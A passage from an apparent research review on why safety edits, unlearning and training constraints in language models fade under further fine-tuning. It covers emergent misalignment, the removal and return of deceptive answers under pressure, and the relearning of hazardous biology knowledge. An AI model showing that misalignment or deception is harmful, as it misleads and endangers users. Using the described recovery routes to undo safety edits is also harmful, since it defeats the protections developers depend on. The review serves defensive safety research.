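Holmov and colleagues conclude that the edits suppress old facts instead of overwriting them. In their account, the edited layer writes an unusually strong signal, and later attention heads attend to it so heavily that the original fact no longer gets through. When they applied the mask during editing, so that the edit could not use those weights, the success rate of edits dropped from 98 to 38 percent.

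*Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) reaches a similar result without training a mask. It breaks the edited matrix into a sum of simple patterns, ordered by size. The edit seems concentrated in the few largest patterns, and removing them often restores the original answer.

These results fit the drift to related terms. Both methods target the edit, whereas fine-tuning on unrelated text weakens it as a side effect and also changes much else. The old fact can therefore still be in the network without becoming the most likely answer.

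The suppression account also suggests that training the unedited layers could disable an edit just by making later heads attend less to its signal. The original answer would then return without the network building a new route to it, much as an ablation can lift existing suppression.

### Relearning after concept neurons are pruned

An earlier study used a cruder intervention. In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) trained three small models to label the names of people, places and organisations in text. They ranked each model's neurons by how differently each one responded to place names and to other words, then set the weights of the top half to zero. They then retrained the models on the same labelling task, which put strong pressure on them to recover.

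The models' F1 scores combine the share of labels that are correct with the share of names found. A perfect score is 1.

| Model and pruned neurons | Before | After pruning | After 2 epochs | After 8 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, place-name neurons | 0.937 | 0.034 | 0.915 | 0.928 |
| DistilGPT2, place-name neurons | 0.434 | 0.385 | 0.454 | 0.507 |
| DistilGPT2, random neurons | 0.443 | 0.219 | 0.330 | 0.453 |

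DistilBERT lost nearly all its ability and regained almost all of it within two epochs of about 15,000 sentences each. Only DistilGPT2 has a random baseline, and random pruning damaged it more than removing the place-name neurons did. The neurons that responded most strongly to place names were evidently not the ones DistilGPT2 needed most for the task.

Lo and colleagues take the slower recovery after random pruning as a sign that losing concept neurons triggers especially rapid adaptation, but the randomly pruned model also had much more to recover. In both cases, DistilGPT2 ended up better than before pruning, so some of the improvement was probably ordinary learning. Giving an unpruned model the same extra training would show how much of it was.

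In DistilBERT, the concept shifted toward earlier layers. Before pruning, the last layer held 22 percent of the neurons that ranked high for place names. After retraining it held 9 percent, and layer 4 of 6 held the largest share, 20 percent. In GPT-2, the high-ranking neurons ended up spread fairly evenly over the layers. Neurons that took up the concept had often responded to something similar before. For example, one DistilBERT neuron that had responded to "Bronze" and "Egyptian" later also responded to "Maltese" and "Malaysian".

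The evidence that the concept moved to earlier layers is weaker than it looks. The measure ranks neurons against one another, so removing the top half, many of them in the last layers, can by itself raise the ranking of neurons elsewhere. The starting figures for DistilGPT2 are also inconsistent. The last layer of the unpruned model holds 26 percent of the high-ranking neurons in the concept-pruning results but 7 percent in the random-pruning results.

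### Recovery in the original heads

In *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025) built on this work by following individual attention heads. They used GPT-2 Small and the sentences about Mary and John, but damaged the model by training it on wrong endings. In one version, the sentences ended with the giver's name. After five epochs, the right name's average lead had fallen from 3.55 logits to −11.06, and a head that normally copies the right name was promoting the wrong one.

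When the researchers then trained the model on correct sentences, it recovered its old mechanism, with the same heads performing their original functions more strongly than before the damage. They found the same pattern in a second task, which involves comparing numbers.

However, this intervention made reversion easy because it changed what the heads did without removing anything, so they were still available for retraining. Training on the correct sentences also strengthens these heads in an undamaged model, where three epochs raised the right name's lead to 11.56. The return of the old mechanism may therefore reflect how GPT-2 learns this task more than any tendency to repair damage.

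In that undamaged model, a backup name mover also became an ordinary name mover, and its contribution to the right answer rose from 0.4 to 1.8. If the same change had followed an edit, it would have looked as if the backup had taken over permanently.

### Distinguishing reversion from rerouting

Ordinary training can also change which parts of an undamaged model produce a behaviour. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) tracks how Pythia-1B makes verbs agree with their subjects. During training, the main attention head carrying information about grammatical number changed from one in layer 15 to one in layer 13, and the neurons that worked with it also changed their connections. So to show that an edit caused rerouting, researchers would have to compare both the pathways and the behaviour of edited and unedited models after the same training.

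Swapping layers between models can help locate such changes. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) examines models trained not to let a cue in the prompt change their answers. The circuit that carried the cue was still in use after training. For two of the training methods, copying a block of the trained model's layers located before that circuit into the original model reproduced 49 to 73 percent of the corrections, while copying the layers after it reproduced at most 8 percent. The same technique could show which layers restored refusal in the models that Glass and colleagues trained.

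The retraining experiment by Chhabra and colleagues is the clearest case of reversion so far, although the heads regained their function, not their exact weights. The best evidence for rerouting comes from Cheng and colleagues' frozen layers. The edit stayed in place, so any recovery had to come from changes elsewhere, but those changes may only have weakened the edit's signal. The pruned models of Lo and colleagues probably rerouted too, since other neurons came to respond to place names, but the researchers did not test whether those neurons caused the recovery. In most of Wen and Zhang's examples, the original fact did not return, so there was no recovery to explain. In the refusal experiment, the weights did not return to their old values, but it is not yet clear whether the model uses a new route or the old direction again.

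## Training while an internal constraint stays in place

A standing constraint acts on the model's activations at every training step, so it restricts a behaviour's usual internal pathway more than a one-off edit does. Ustaomeroglu and Qu tested one such constraint, the BLOCK-EM penalty, and then investigated how training got around it.

They targeted emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad behaviour becomes harmful in general. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it when they trained GPT-4o to write insecure code and the model began to give malicious answers to unrelated questions. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found the same effect after training on bad advice about health, law, money and other subjects. When they asked a model trained on bad car-maintenance advice for quick ways to make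 money, its suggestions included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

In this case training creates a behaviour instead of restoring one, since the original models were not broadly misaligned. But training can still produce that behaviour in different ways.

### Choosing what to block

The features to block were latents from a sparse autoencoder, which approximates an activation vector as a sum of fixed directions, most of which have zero strength for any one token. In GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues found a "toxic persona" latent that controlled emergent misalignment especially well. Adding its direction to the activations made the original model misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

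Ustaomeroglu and Qu adapted this method to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using an autoencoder with about 131,000 latents at layer 20 of 32. They fine-tuned the model on 5,900 examples of incorrect financial advice to get a misaligned version, then narrowed down the latents in three steps:

1. They ran both versions on 44 prompts and kept the 250 latents whose average activation had risen most, along with the 250 whose activation had fallen most.
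2. They pushed each of these latents in the original model the way fine-tuning had moved it, to see whether this caused misalignment. They also pushed it the opposite way in the misaligned model, to see whether this repaired the damage. About 80 latents remained.
3. They varied the strength of the push for each remaining latent, ruled out any strength that made more than 10 percent of answers incoherent, and kept the 20 latents with the best results.

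The causal tests in the last two steps made blocking more effective. Blocking 20 random latents didn't reduce misalignment, and blocking the 20 with the largest shifts in activation reduced it only partly. Misalignment dropped sharply when the blocked set grew from 10 latents to 13, but blocking only the three added latents had little effect.

With the 20 latents chosen, Ustaomeroglu and Qu went back to the original model and fine-tuned it again, this time adding λ times a penalty to the loss. For each token of a training answer,

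penalty = Σ max(0, zₖ − bₖ)² + Σ max(0, bₖ − zₖ)²

Here zₖ is the activation of latent k in the model during training, and bₖ is its activation in a frozen copy of the original model on the same text. The first sum covers latents that had risen in the misaligned version, and the second covers those that had fallen. If a latent in the first sum has bₖ = 2, then zₖ = 3 adds 1 to that sum and zₖ = 1 adds nothing.

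The formula also shows how far training can violate the constraint. If raising a latent lowers the task loss at a rate of g per unit, training settles where g = 2λ(zₖ − bₖ), so the latent exceeds its original level by g/(2λ).

### Results after one epoch

After one epoch without the penalty, the model gave misaligned answers 40 percent of the time on 29 prompts not used to choose the latents. With λ = 1,000, the rate was 21 percent. With λ = 100,000, it was 2.8 percent, but 12 percent of the answers were incoherent.

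Constraining the same 20 latents also reduced misalignment from other kinds of bad training data, such as legal advice and insecure code. At λ = 13,000, misalignment fell by an average of 93 percent across six domains. Incoherence rose by only 2.7 percentage points, and the models were about 4 percent worse at their training task of giving bad advice. Constraining a set of 42 latents reduced misalignment by 95 to 98 percent (the paper's figures differ slightly from place to place).

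The penalty's gradient reaches only layers up to layer 20, so the task loss alone trains the later layers. Freezing them gave a better result on the financial data. Misalignment fell from 38 to 3 percent while incoherence stayed near its starting level, even with a strong penalty.

Riché, Tan and colleagues raise a general objection to tests of this kind in *Inoculation Adapters* (2026). If the wanted trait is narrow bad advice and the unwanted trait is its generalisation, any method that limits generalisation will look good, even though developers usually want models to generalise. The objection is weaker against BLOCK-EM, because blocking random latents did not help. BLOCK-EM also outperformed a much broader limit on change, a penalty on any departure from the original model's outputs.

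### The return of misalignment

Ustaomeroglu and Qu then kept training for more epochs with the penalty still in force. Misalignment gradually returned even when the penalty was strong, reaching about 32 percent after two epochs with λ = 3,000. But the penalty's value stayed near zero throughout, so the blocked latents had hardly moved in the forbidden direction on the training answers.

They considered three explanations. The latents could have changed meaning as the model changed, so the penalty no longer covered the original mechanism. Other features at layer 20 or earlier could have taken over. Or the later layers could have learned to produce misalignment from the constrained signal they received.

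The evidence that the latents kept their meaning is indirect. The autoencoder still reconstructed the activations at layer 20 well after the extra training, and earlier research found that such features often carry over from a base model to its chat version. But an autoencoder can reconstruct activations well even if some of its latents now play a different role. Steering the original 20 latents in the retrained model would test more directly whether they still control misalignment.

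The evidence about the later layers is better. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu froze layers 21 to 32 and repeated the long training, misalignment still returned, so it didn't depend on changes in those layers. They also tried activation patching: each time the misaligned model generated a token, they replaced its state at layer 20 with the original model's state. Misalignment fell to zero, with no incoherent answers and 2 percent refusals. The retrained later layers evidently could not produce misalignment without a signal from layer 20.

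In another patching experiment, they replaced only the prompt's states, one layer at a time. Patching earlier layers reduced misalignment more, which they treat as weak evidence that the cause lies in those layers. But earlier patches should have somewhat more effect anyway, because a patch at layer 5 changes what all 27 later layers receive about the prompt, while a patch at layer 30 affects only two.

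Repeating the search on the retrained model revealed 20 other latents at layer 20 that could still influence misalignment. Each latent's score adds the misalignment it can cause in the original model to the misalignment it can remove from the misaligned one. The new latents scored 14 percent on average, compared with 24 percent for the original set. Blocking 100 latents drawn from both searches kept misalignment lower throughout the long training.

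Ustaomeroglu and Qu conclude that the model came to use other features at or before layer 20 during training. This would be rerouting, as in the toy model when one path stays clamped and the others grow. I think it is the most likely of the three explanations, but the improvement from blocking 100 latents adds little support, because larger sets generally reduced misalignment more and, in the one-epoch tests, the source of the latents made little difference between sets of the same size. Blocking 100 latents chosen without reference to the retrained model would be a fairer comparison.

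Another limitation is that the near-zero penalty covers only the training answers. Misalignment appeared on other prompts, where the 20 blocked latents might still have been active. Measuring the latents on those prompts would show whether training kept them inactive in general or only when the model gave financial advice.

### Deleting a trait or supplying it

BLOCK-EM is designed to prevent a change that lowers the training loss. Two related methods also intervene only during training, but they treat the unwanted trait in opposite ways.

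Helena Casademunt and colleagues introduced concept ablation fine-tuning in 2025. It deletes the trait from the residual stream at selected layers:

h ← h − QQᵀh

The columns of Q are directions that represent the unwanted concept, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others. The projection is the same one used in the refusal edits, but it is applied to activations instead of weights and repeated at every training step. Because it also applies to the gradients, the model learns the task without using those directions.

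Preventative steering, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced the same year, supplies the trait instead:

h ← h + αd

Here d is the average difference between the model's activations when it shows the trait and when it doesn't, and α sets the strength of the push. Pushing a model towards a trait stops it from learning that trait because there is then nothing about the trait left to learn from the training data.

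The toy model makes this clearer. Let t be the strength of the trait in the data and c the amount that the intervention supplies:

s = c + w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ
L = (p/2)(t − s)²

As before, the other paths can still grow after one is deleted. Supplying c = t instead makes s equal to t from the start, so training doesn't make any path grow. The table is for 100 paths that start at zero and data with t = 1.

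| Intervention during training | Trait at the end of training | Trait once the intervention stops |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| One path deleted | 1 | 1 |
| Half the trait supplied | 1 | 0.5 |
| The whole trait supplied | 1 | 0 |
| 1.5 times the trait supplied | 1 | −0.5 |

In the last row, compensation helps the designer. Training changes the weights to cancel the excess, and that change remains when the steering stops, much as a suppressor mutation remains in the genome when researchers restore a lost gene. After a deletion, compensation works against the designer, because the paths that grew to replace the deleted one still carry the unwanted trait.

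### What remains when the steering stops

The clearest sign of such overcompensation comes from training on harmless data. In *Follow-up Experiments on Preventative Steering* (2025), Chen and Andy Arditi fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on ordinary medical answers. Without steering, this training did not make the model more sycophantic or more prone to hallucination. When they steered towards either trait during training, the finished model scored close to zero on it, below its level before training. The toy model predicts this. If the model and the data are both at 0.2 and steering adds 0.2, training must remove 0.2 to match the data, which leaves the model at zero when the steering stops. But Chen and Arditi measured only behaviour, so it isn't clear what changed in the weights.

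Preventative steering also let the same model learn 1,000 recent facts without making it hallucinate more. Ordinary fine-tuning raised its accuracy on the facts from about 6 to 93 percent but also increased hallucination. With preventative steering strong enough to keep hallucination at its starting level, accuracy reached 79 percent. Subtracting the hallucination direction from the ordinarily fine-tuned model's activations while it ran could also bring hallucination back to that level, but accuracy fell to 37 percent.

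The method is less reliable when the fine-tuning data strongly increase the trait. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) tested it on three models whose fine-tuning data raised sycophancy and hallucination scores to between 89 and 100 percent. The strongest steering they tried left sycophancy at 28 to 76 percent and hallucination at 70 to 95 percent. They steered at a single layer, whereas Chen and Arditi steered at all of them, which might explain some of the difference. Each of their results comes from one training run.

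Steering towards hallucination also changed how the models responded to harmful requests. The success rate of attacks on HarmBench, a set of such requests, fell from 61 to 22 percent in Llama-3.1-8B and from 72 to 4 percent in Qwen2.5-7B. Tang and colleagues suggest that the hallucination data had weakened refusal and the steering counteracted this. The steering direction therefore seems to have affected more than hallucination. The side effect was mostly beneficial here, but steering towards sycophancy slightly raised the success rate of attacks on Llama, from 8.2 to 11.9 percent.

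Riché and colleagues compared preventative steering, which supplies a direction during training, with concept ablation, which deletes one. In nine setups, they trained models on data that combined a wanted trait, such as answering in French, with an unwanted one, such as emergent misalignment. On average, steering was better than ablation at balancing retention of the wanted trait against suppression of the unwanted one. However, the confidence intervals were wide, and the comparison somewhat favoured steering. In four setups, they reported the best of three steering vectors but made no similar selection for concept ablation, which used directions from a different source than in the original method.

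Their own method gives better evidence for why supplying a trait works. They train a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, to produce only the unwanted trait. They attach it to the model, freeze it during the main training and then remove it. An adapter with random weights of the same overall size gave no protection, and one trained on an unrelated trait gave much less. In most setups, the adapter for the unwanted trait also lowered the loss at the start of training, as it should if it already accounts for part of the data.

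Riché and colleagues suggest a further benefit from removing the adapter. If the model still learns some of the unwanted trait, what it learns may build on the adapter and so stop working without it. This is plausible, but they haven't tested it separately.

A prompt can also supply the trait. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that training with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" almost completely prevented three datasets from causing emergent misalignment when the instruction was later removed. But Riché and colleagues found that models trained this way could become misaligned again when given related prompts, even ones that told them not to be malicious. A low score for the trait after the intervention ends may therefore mean either that the model didn't learn the trait or that it learned to show it only under conditions like those in training.

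### When training weakens the intervention

Compensation can also make a steering direction less useful. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) trained models on Dolci, an open dataset of preferred and rejected answers. Some of the preferred answers complied with harmful requests, and training on them weakened the models' refusals. To counter this, Bhalla and colleagues steered the models with a refusal direction while the models processed the preferred answers.

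Afterwards they measured how often the models refused at different steering strengths. The refusal direction had become less effective in models trained under this steering. Computing a new direction from the trained model recovered only some of the effect, so a simple rotation of the old direction can't be the full explanation.

Bhalla and colleagues argue that when training on the data pushes the model towards the opposite of what the intervention promotes, "the model has an incentive to fight the intervention". Gradient descent can then lower the loss by cancelling the intervention's effect. They had more success when they steered towards refusal on the rejected answers, so that the steering itself accounted for the pattern they didn't want the model to learn. This also preserved more of the direction's effect.

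The toy model's two-factor path shows how cancelling an intervention can weaken it. As before, u is the writing along the direction and v the response of later layers. With an added amount c, the trait's strength is

s = (u + c)v

Suppose that u = 0.2 and v = 1, and that s = 0.2 fits the data. Steering with c = 1 raises s to 1.2. Training could bring s back to 0.2 by lowering u to −0.8, which offsets the steering, or by lowering v to about 0.17, which reduces the response to it. Adding the direction again would still raise s by 1 if u changed, but by only about 0.17 if v changed.

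The gradient for u is proportional to v, while the gradient for v is proportional to u + c. Strong steering therefore makes training more likely to reduce the response, at least in this simple case. Changing u would shift the curve of refusal against steering strength sideways, and changing v would flatten it. Bhalla and colleagues report a loss of efficacy that could involve both changes.

Steering worked better when the researchers added unwanted traits to the training data, such as a tendency to mention goblins. They rewrote answers to 5 percent of the prompts to show a trait, then steered the model towards that trait during preference training. This substantially reduced how often the finished models showed it. The steering supplied something the data already contained, so training was less likely to cancel it.

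Goodfire concludes from cases like these that, as a general rule, training methods should not fight gradient descent, for example by removing a concept's direction from the gradient. Its essay reports better results from a method for reducing hallucination, in which a detector provides the reward by reading a frozen copy of the model, which training cannot change to fool the detector. The method reportedly remained effective over billions of tokens of reinforcement learning, and the detector still worked on the trained model.

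This is the view of a company that develops such methods, and the essay refers to forthcoming work for the evidence. It claims only that training has not defeated some of the company's methods "so far". The same was true of Ustaomeroglu and Qu's BLOCK-EM after one epoch, but not after longer training.

Goodfire lists concept ablation fine-tuning among its inspirations, although deleting a concept seems to break its own rule. The method and the rule are compatible if the data don't require the concept. Chen and Arditi describe how a model trained on examples of insecure code can either learn the narrow task of writing vulnerable code or become the kind of assistant that would deceive its users. If both fit the data almost equally well, deleting the second option raises the training loss very little, and a modest constraint can lead the model to learn the first. BLOCK-EM's results after one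 epoch fit this account. Misalignment returned later, which suggests that broad misalignment still lowered the loss slightly, enough for more training to bring it back. Testing this would require measuring how much of the remaining loss on bad financial advice disappears as misalignment returns.

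## What this predicts for safety edits that must last

BLOCK-EM looked successful after one epoch and failed after several, so a good score right after an intervention is a poor guide to how long the effect will last. Many safety edits have to survive further training, because companies can't stop other people from training a model whose weights are public, and they usually keep training their private models themselves. Each mechanism that helps organisms withstand damage suggests something about which edits will survive.

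| Mechanism | Prediction for a safety edit | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Degeneracy | An edit at one site leaks, and edits at several sites together remove more than the sum of their separate effects | Joint edits remove no more than that sum |
| Damage-triggered response | How an edit removes a function matters more than which function it removes | Recovery is the same after edits that remove one function in different ways |
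| Compensatory evolution or training | The edit lasts until later training favours the behaviour, and recovery leaves the edit mostly in place | Recovery is the same whatever the later data, or always requires undoing the edit |
| Canalization | A disposition built in by training withstands many small disturbances, then fails abruptly | Each bit of opposing training weakens it equally, from the first bit on |

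A correct prediction doesn't prove the mechanism behind it, since another mechanism may predict the same thing. The refusal experiments already fit the third row, because refusals returned mainly after training that contained refusals, while the edited weights hardly moved. But those experiments cover only one behaviour and one kind of edit. Research on unlearning, which aims to remove particular knowledge or capabilities from a model, provides a broader test.

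### Knowledge that comes back

Most unlearning methods use a forget set, which covers the knowledge to remove, and a retain set, on which the model should behave as before. Researchers often test the result on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions used as a proxy measure of hazardous knowledge in biology and computer security. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores about 25 percent.

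McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026), in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*, developed a method called K-FADE that needs only a few large steps:

θ ← θ + ηG⁻¹∇F(θ)

F rises as the answers in the forget set become less probable. The matrix G measures how much changing the weights would alter the model's outputs on the retain set, so multiplying by its inverse favours changes that hardly affect those outputs. If two weights have the same gradient but G is 100 times as large for the first, the second moves 100 times as far.

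K-FADE reduced the biology score of Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter chat model, from 64.3 to 30.1 percent. Two earlier methods did about equally well, including RMU, which pushes the model's activations on the forget set towards a random direction. McKinney and colleagues then fine-tuned the unlearned models on Wikipedia text, harmless biology papers or a small part of the forget set. The models regained nearly all of their biology score within 200 steps. For the earlier methods, even Wikipedia text was enough to restore it. K-FADE resisted Wikipedia text best, but it did not withstand training on related documents.

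The way K-FADE chooses its changes may explain this. The team calculated G on the same Wikipedia dataset, so the edit lies mostly where the loss on Wikipedia text is nearly flat, and training on that text produces little gradient there. This situation is close to the toy model's p = 0 case, in which the data don't exercise the behaviour. The team did not test this explanation.

A developer who still controls the weights can restore part of the unlearning cheaply by adding the same weight change again:

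new weights = fine-tuned weights + (unlearned weights − original weights)

Repeating the old edit lowered the biology score even in models that had been trained directly on the forget set, and it worked better for K-FADE than for the earlier methods. If training had moved the knowledge to entirely different components, the repeated edit should have done little. The recovered knowledge therefore seems to depend at least partly on the computations that the edit disrupts.

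### Which data bring it back

Wikipedia text doesn't require knowledge of hazardous biology, so its effect on the earlier methods seems to contradict the prediction that recovery depends on what later training favours. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) saw the same effect with more data. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, they fine-tuned an unlearned Qwen3.5 model on 250 million tokens of ordinary instruction data with the life-science parts removed. This raised the model's biology score from 44.1 percent after RMU to 78.3 percent, close to the original 83.2.

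However, the gradient argument depends on whether the weight changes that lower the new loss also strengthen the old behaviour. Two texts can produce similar weight changes without sharing a topic. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, using invented authors. They made Llama-2-7B unlearn facts about ten of them and checked whether it could still give their full names. Then they fine-tuned it on one of two harmless datasets. One contained other questions about the same ten authors, such as where they were born. The other contained questions about the full names of different authors, in the same form as the forgotten questions.

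They measured similarity of form by counting the single-character edits needed to turn one text into another:

similarity = 1 − edits / length of the longer text

Training on name questions about other authors consistently brought back more of the forgotten names than training on other questions about the same authors. The name questions were also more similar to the forgotten questions, with an average similarity of 0.45 compared with 0.23. After 50 steps of one unlearning method, the name questions restored some names within a few training steps, while the questions about the same authors restored nothing even with long training.

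When Yoon and colleagues trained models for the same number of steps on every dataset, most of the advantage of related topics disappeared. Meaningless filler text restored about as much trivia about Harry Potter as text about Harry Potter did. An earlier benchmark had suggested that topic matters most, but it used one pass through datasets of different sizes, so models trained on the larger ones had taken more steps.

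Unlearning may have taught the model to stop completing a certain form of answer. If so, training on that form with other names would reverse the unlearning, and the forgotten names would have been in the weights all along. Yoon and colleagues also found that training on the name questions changes the weights in much the same direction as training on the forgotten material. Paraphrasing the forget set into varied forms before unlearning made the models forget faster and relearn less, as expected if the fixed form was part of the problem.

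In transcriptional adaptation, sequence similarity also matters more than function. The resemblance to networks is superficial, though, because similar sentences affect a network only through the gradients they produce.

Removed behaviour can be harder to restore with harmless data than removed knowledge. Tang and Khanna (2026), in *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets*, studied two 32-billion-parameter reasoning models that answered correctly when asked neutrally but affirmed falsehoods under pressure, for example when told to please the user. They trained the models to answer under pressure as they did when asked neutrally. The table gives the percentage of answers that an automatic check flagged as affirming the falsehood.

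| Stage | QwQ-32B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 71.1 | 63.1 |
| After removal | 1.1 | 4.9 |
| After removal and 100 steps on honest answers | 2.2 | 5.8 |
| After removal and 10 steps on deceptive answers | 65.2 | 82.5 |

A hundred training steps on honest answers had little effect, while ten on deceptive answers restored most of the deception. The same ten deceptive examples made the original models deceptive on only 44 and 31 percent of the questions they had previously answered honestly under pressure. Tang and Khanna take this as a sign that removed deception is easier to restore than new deception is to train. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because those questions are probably the ones on which deception is hardest to train. Tang and Khanna's probe results also suggest that the models still detected the pressure after the removal,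 and that the removal worked mainly by a shift in late layers that cancelled the pressure's effect. A few training steps can reverse such a shift.

These results support the first half of the compensatory prediction if "favours" refers to gradients. That reading makes the prediction less useful to developers, because they can't tell from a dataset's topic whether the dataset is safe. The prediction would fail if gradient alignment, measured before training, had no relation to later recovery. The unlearning results leave the second half open because the researchers did not report whether recovery reversed the edits. The evidence that recovery leaves an edit in place still comes from the refusal experiments and from facts lost while the edited layers were frozen.

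### One site or several

Jin and colleagues' method, REX, tests the degeneracy prediction, although they designed it for another purpose. REX works on mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. REX adds eight new experts to every layer, copied from the experts that the router chooses more for hazardous text than for ordinary text. During training, hazardous text updates only the new experts, while ordinary text passes only through the old ones. The developer then deletes the new experts and applies a light round of RMU to remove hazardous knowledge that remains in the rest of the model.

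For one model, Intern-S2, the biology scores make it possible to compare each step alone with both together:

| | New experts kept | New experts deleted |
|---|---|---|
| No cleanup | 79.4 | 64.3 |
| Cleanup | 61.9 | 29.6 |

Deleting the experts lowers the score by 15.1 points and the cleanup lowers it by 17.5, so together they should lower it by 32.6 if their effects add up, but the drop is 49.8. Yeast geneticists look for this pattern when they delete two genes. Each step lowers the score on its own, so neither removes something that was working against the right answers. The excess remains when the percentages are converted to log odds, which allows for scores flattening out near the top.

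In a control, deleting eight old experts per layer at random left the score at 78.9 percent, averaged over five random choices, so the result depends on which experts are deleted. But the cleanup came after the deletion and so targeted whatever knowledge was left. Two edits designed independently might complement each other less well.

The joint edit also lasted better. After the 250 million tokens of fine-tuning, REX had lost 20 percent of its effect on biology in Qwen3.5, 47 percent in Intern-S2 and 17 percent in Gemma 4. RMU alone had lost 87, 97 and 64 percent. Fine-tuning the original models without unlearning changed their scores by about one point at most, so ordinary learning doesn't explain these losses.

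However, the comparison only covers fine-tuning by someone who has the new experts. Jin and colleagues reattached the experts before fine-tuning and deleted them again afterwards, so the experts could absorb whatever the model relearned and the second deletion would remove it. A company can do this during its own training, but someone who downloads the public model doesn't have the experts. The comparison doesn't test how much the model would relearn without them.

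### Same outputs, different recovery

The damage-triggered mechanism predicts that the form of an edit matters more than the function it removes. The form does matter in networks, but apparently for a different reason.

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, prove that a model's outputs can carry no information about the right answers and yet one training step can be enough to restore them. A simple version of their argument uses an output wf, where w is a weight and f is a fixed feature of the input. The right answer y is either 1 or −1, and the loss is half the squared error. If an edit sets w to zero, the output is always zero and reveals nothing about y. One gradient step then gives

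w = ηfy

With η = 1 and f = 1, the output recovers fully to y after that step. With f = 0.1, it takes about 69 steps to recover halfway, even though both edited models start with equally little information about the answer. The toy model's two-factor path likewise regrows slowly when its intact factor is small.

Removing information may still be useful, but the proof means that a developer can't infer slow recovery from its absence without also knowing how the model will respond to training. The timing of earlier training can also matter. When Rosati and colleagues gave a small language model the same amount of training on a task at different points, it tended to recover the task faster if that training had come later.

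Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, found a similar gap between outputs and later learning. They began with a model that had never seen the facts about 20 invented authors, and applied several unlearning methods to make it even less likely to produce those facts. They then trained each version on the facts and measured how much of the answers it could reproduce, on a scale from 0 to 1. The score rose from 0.032 to 0.257 after RMU and from 0.112 to 0.326 after NPO. The two versions gained almost the same amount, although the RMU version started with a much lower score.

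None of this requires a damage response like the one in the zebrafish mutants. In these networks, the form of the edit matters once further training begins, because it determines the gradients. If the networks had a true damage response, edits that remove the same contribution would produce different amounts of compensation even before that training.

### Whether failure is abrupt

Canalization applies to later training only by analogy. Tang and Khanna report the closest result to this prediction. They hardened their deception removal by simulating an attempt to retrain the model and training it to stay honest afterwards. After this hardening, ten training steps on deceptive answers left the flagged rate at only 4.0 percent in QwQ and 10.7 percent in the DeepSeek model. With twenty-five pairs, the protection failed in QwQ.

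This pattern can come from a steady internal change, even though it looks like a disposition that holds up to a point and then gives way. Suppose the probability of deception is a logistic function of an internal score that starts at −6, and each deceptive example raises the score by 0.3. The probability is 0.2 percent at first, 5 percent after ten examples and 82 percent after twenty-five, though nothing inside the model has failed abruptly. A threshold alone could also explain Waddington's fly wings.

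The hardening also included training against a short attack of sixteen steps, so its limits may reflect that training rather than a general tendency to resist disturbance. Testing the prediction would require trying many more amounts of opposing training and using a continuous measure, such as the log odds of a deceptive answer. If the log odds rise steadily from the first example, the disposition is not canalized in the sense used in the table.

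Training a model to answer as if there were no pressure also taught it to ignore its instructions, and hardening made this worse. When asked to keep 30 secrets, the original QwQ kept 27 and the hardened version kept 2. Tang and Khanna avoided most of this damage with a different method, in which the model's reasoning acknowledges the pressure before the model answers honestly. But that method was about as easy to undo as the original removal, and they have not yet combined it with hardening.

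### What each remedy changes

Since unlearning by further training mostly leaves knowledge within reach, other remedies change what the model learns, where it learns it, which weights carry the result, or how quickly training can alter them. A useful way to compare them is

relative recovery cost = training needed by the treated model / training needed by a model that never learned the material

A value near 0 means the edit mostly hid the knowledge. A value of 1 means relearning it takes as much training as learning it the first time, which is about the most one can expect from removal alone.

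Filtering the pretraining data keeps the model from learning the material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after removing documents that contained terms from a list of biological keywords. The strictest filter removed 8.4 percent of the pretraining documents. The models did as well as an unfiltered one on unrelated tasks, and they resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. The best methods applied after pretraining had lasted less than a tenth as long.

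A filtered model can still use the missing knowledge if someone puts it in the prompt or gives the model a search tool, just as the virus without its own ligase did well in hosts that supplied the enzyme. The model also learns as usual from any target documents the filter misses.

Localization addresses that weakness by confining the unwanted knowledge to parts of the network that the developer can delete. Alex Cloud and colleagues introduced this idea in 2024 and called it gradient routing. In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), Shilov, Cloud and colleagues improved on it with a method called SGTM. They reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons in each layer of a small model. Text labelled as biology updated only the reserved parts, and they switched those parts off while training on some of the other text. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero.

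Unlabelled text on the same topic tends to update the reserved parts too, because the network already uses them for that topic. In an experiment with English and Spanish stories, Shilov and colleagues left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved parts, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on about 1 million tokens of it.

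They also measured how long different models took to relearn biology from Wikipedia, up to the level of a model trained on everything:

| Method | Steps | Biology tokens | Relative recovery cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU after ordinary training | 50 | 13 million | 0.14 |
| Filtering out biology articles | 325 | 85 million | 0.93 |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million | 1.00 |
| Filtering out biology and related subjects | 350 | 92 million | 1.00 |

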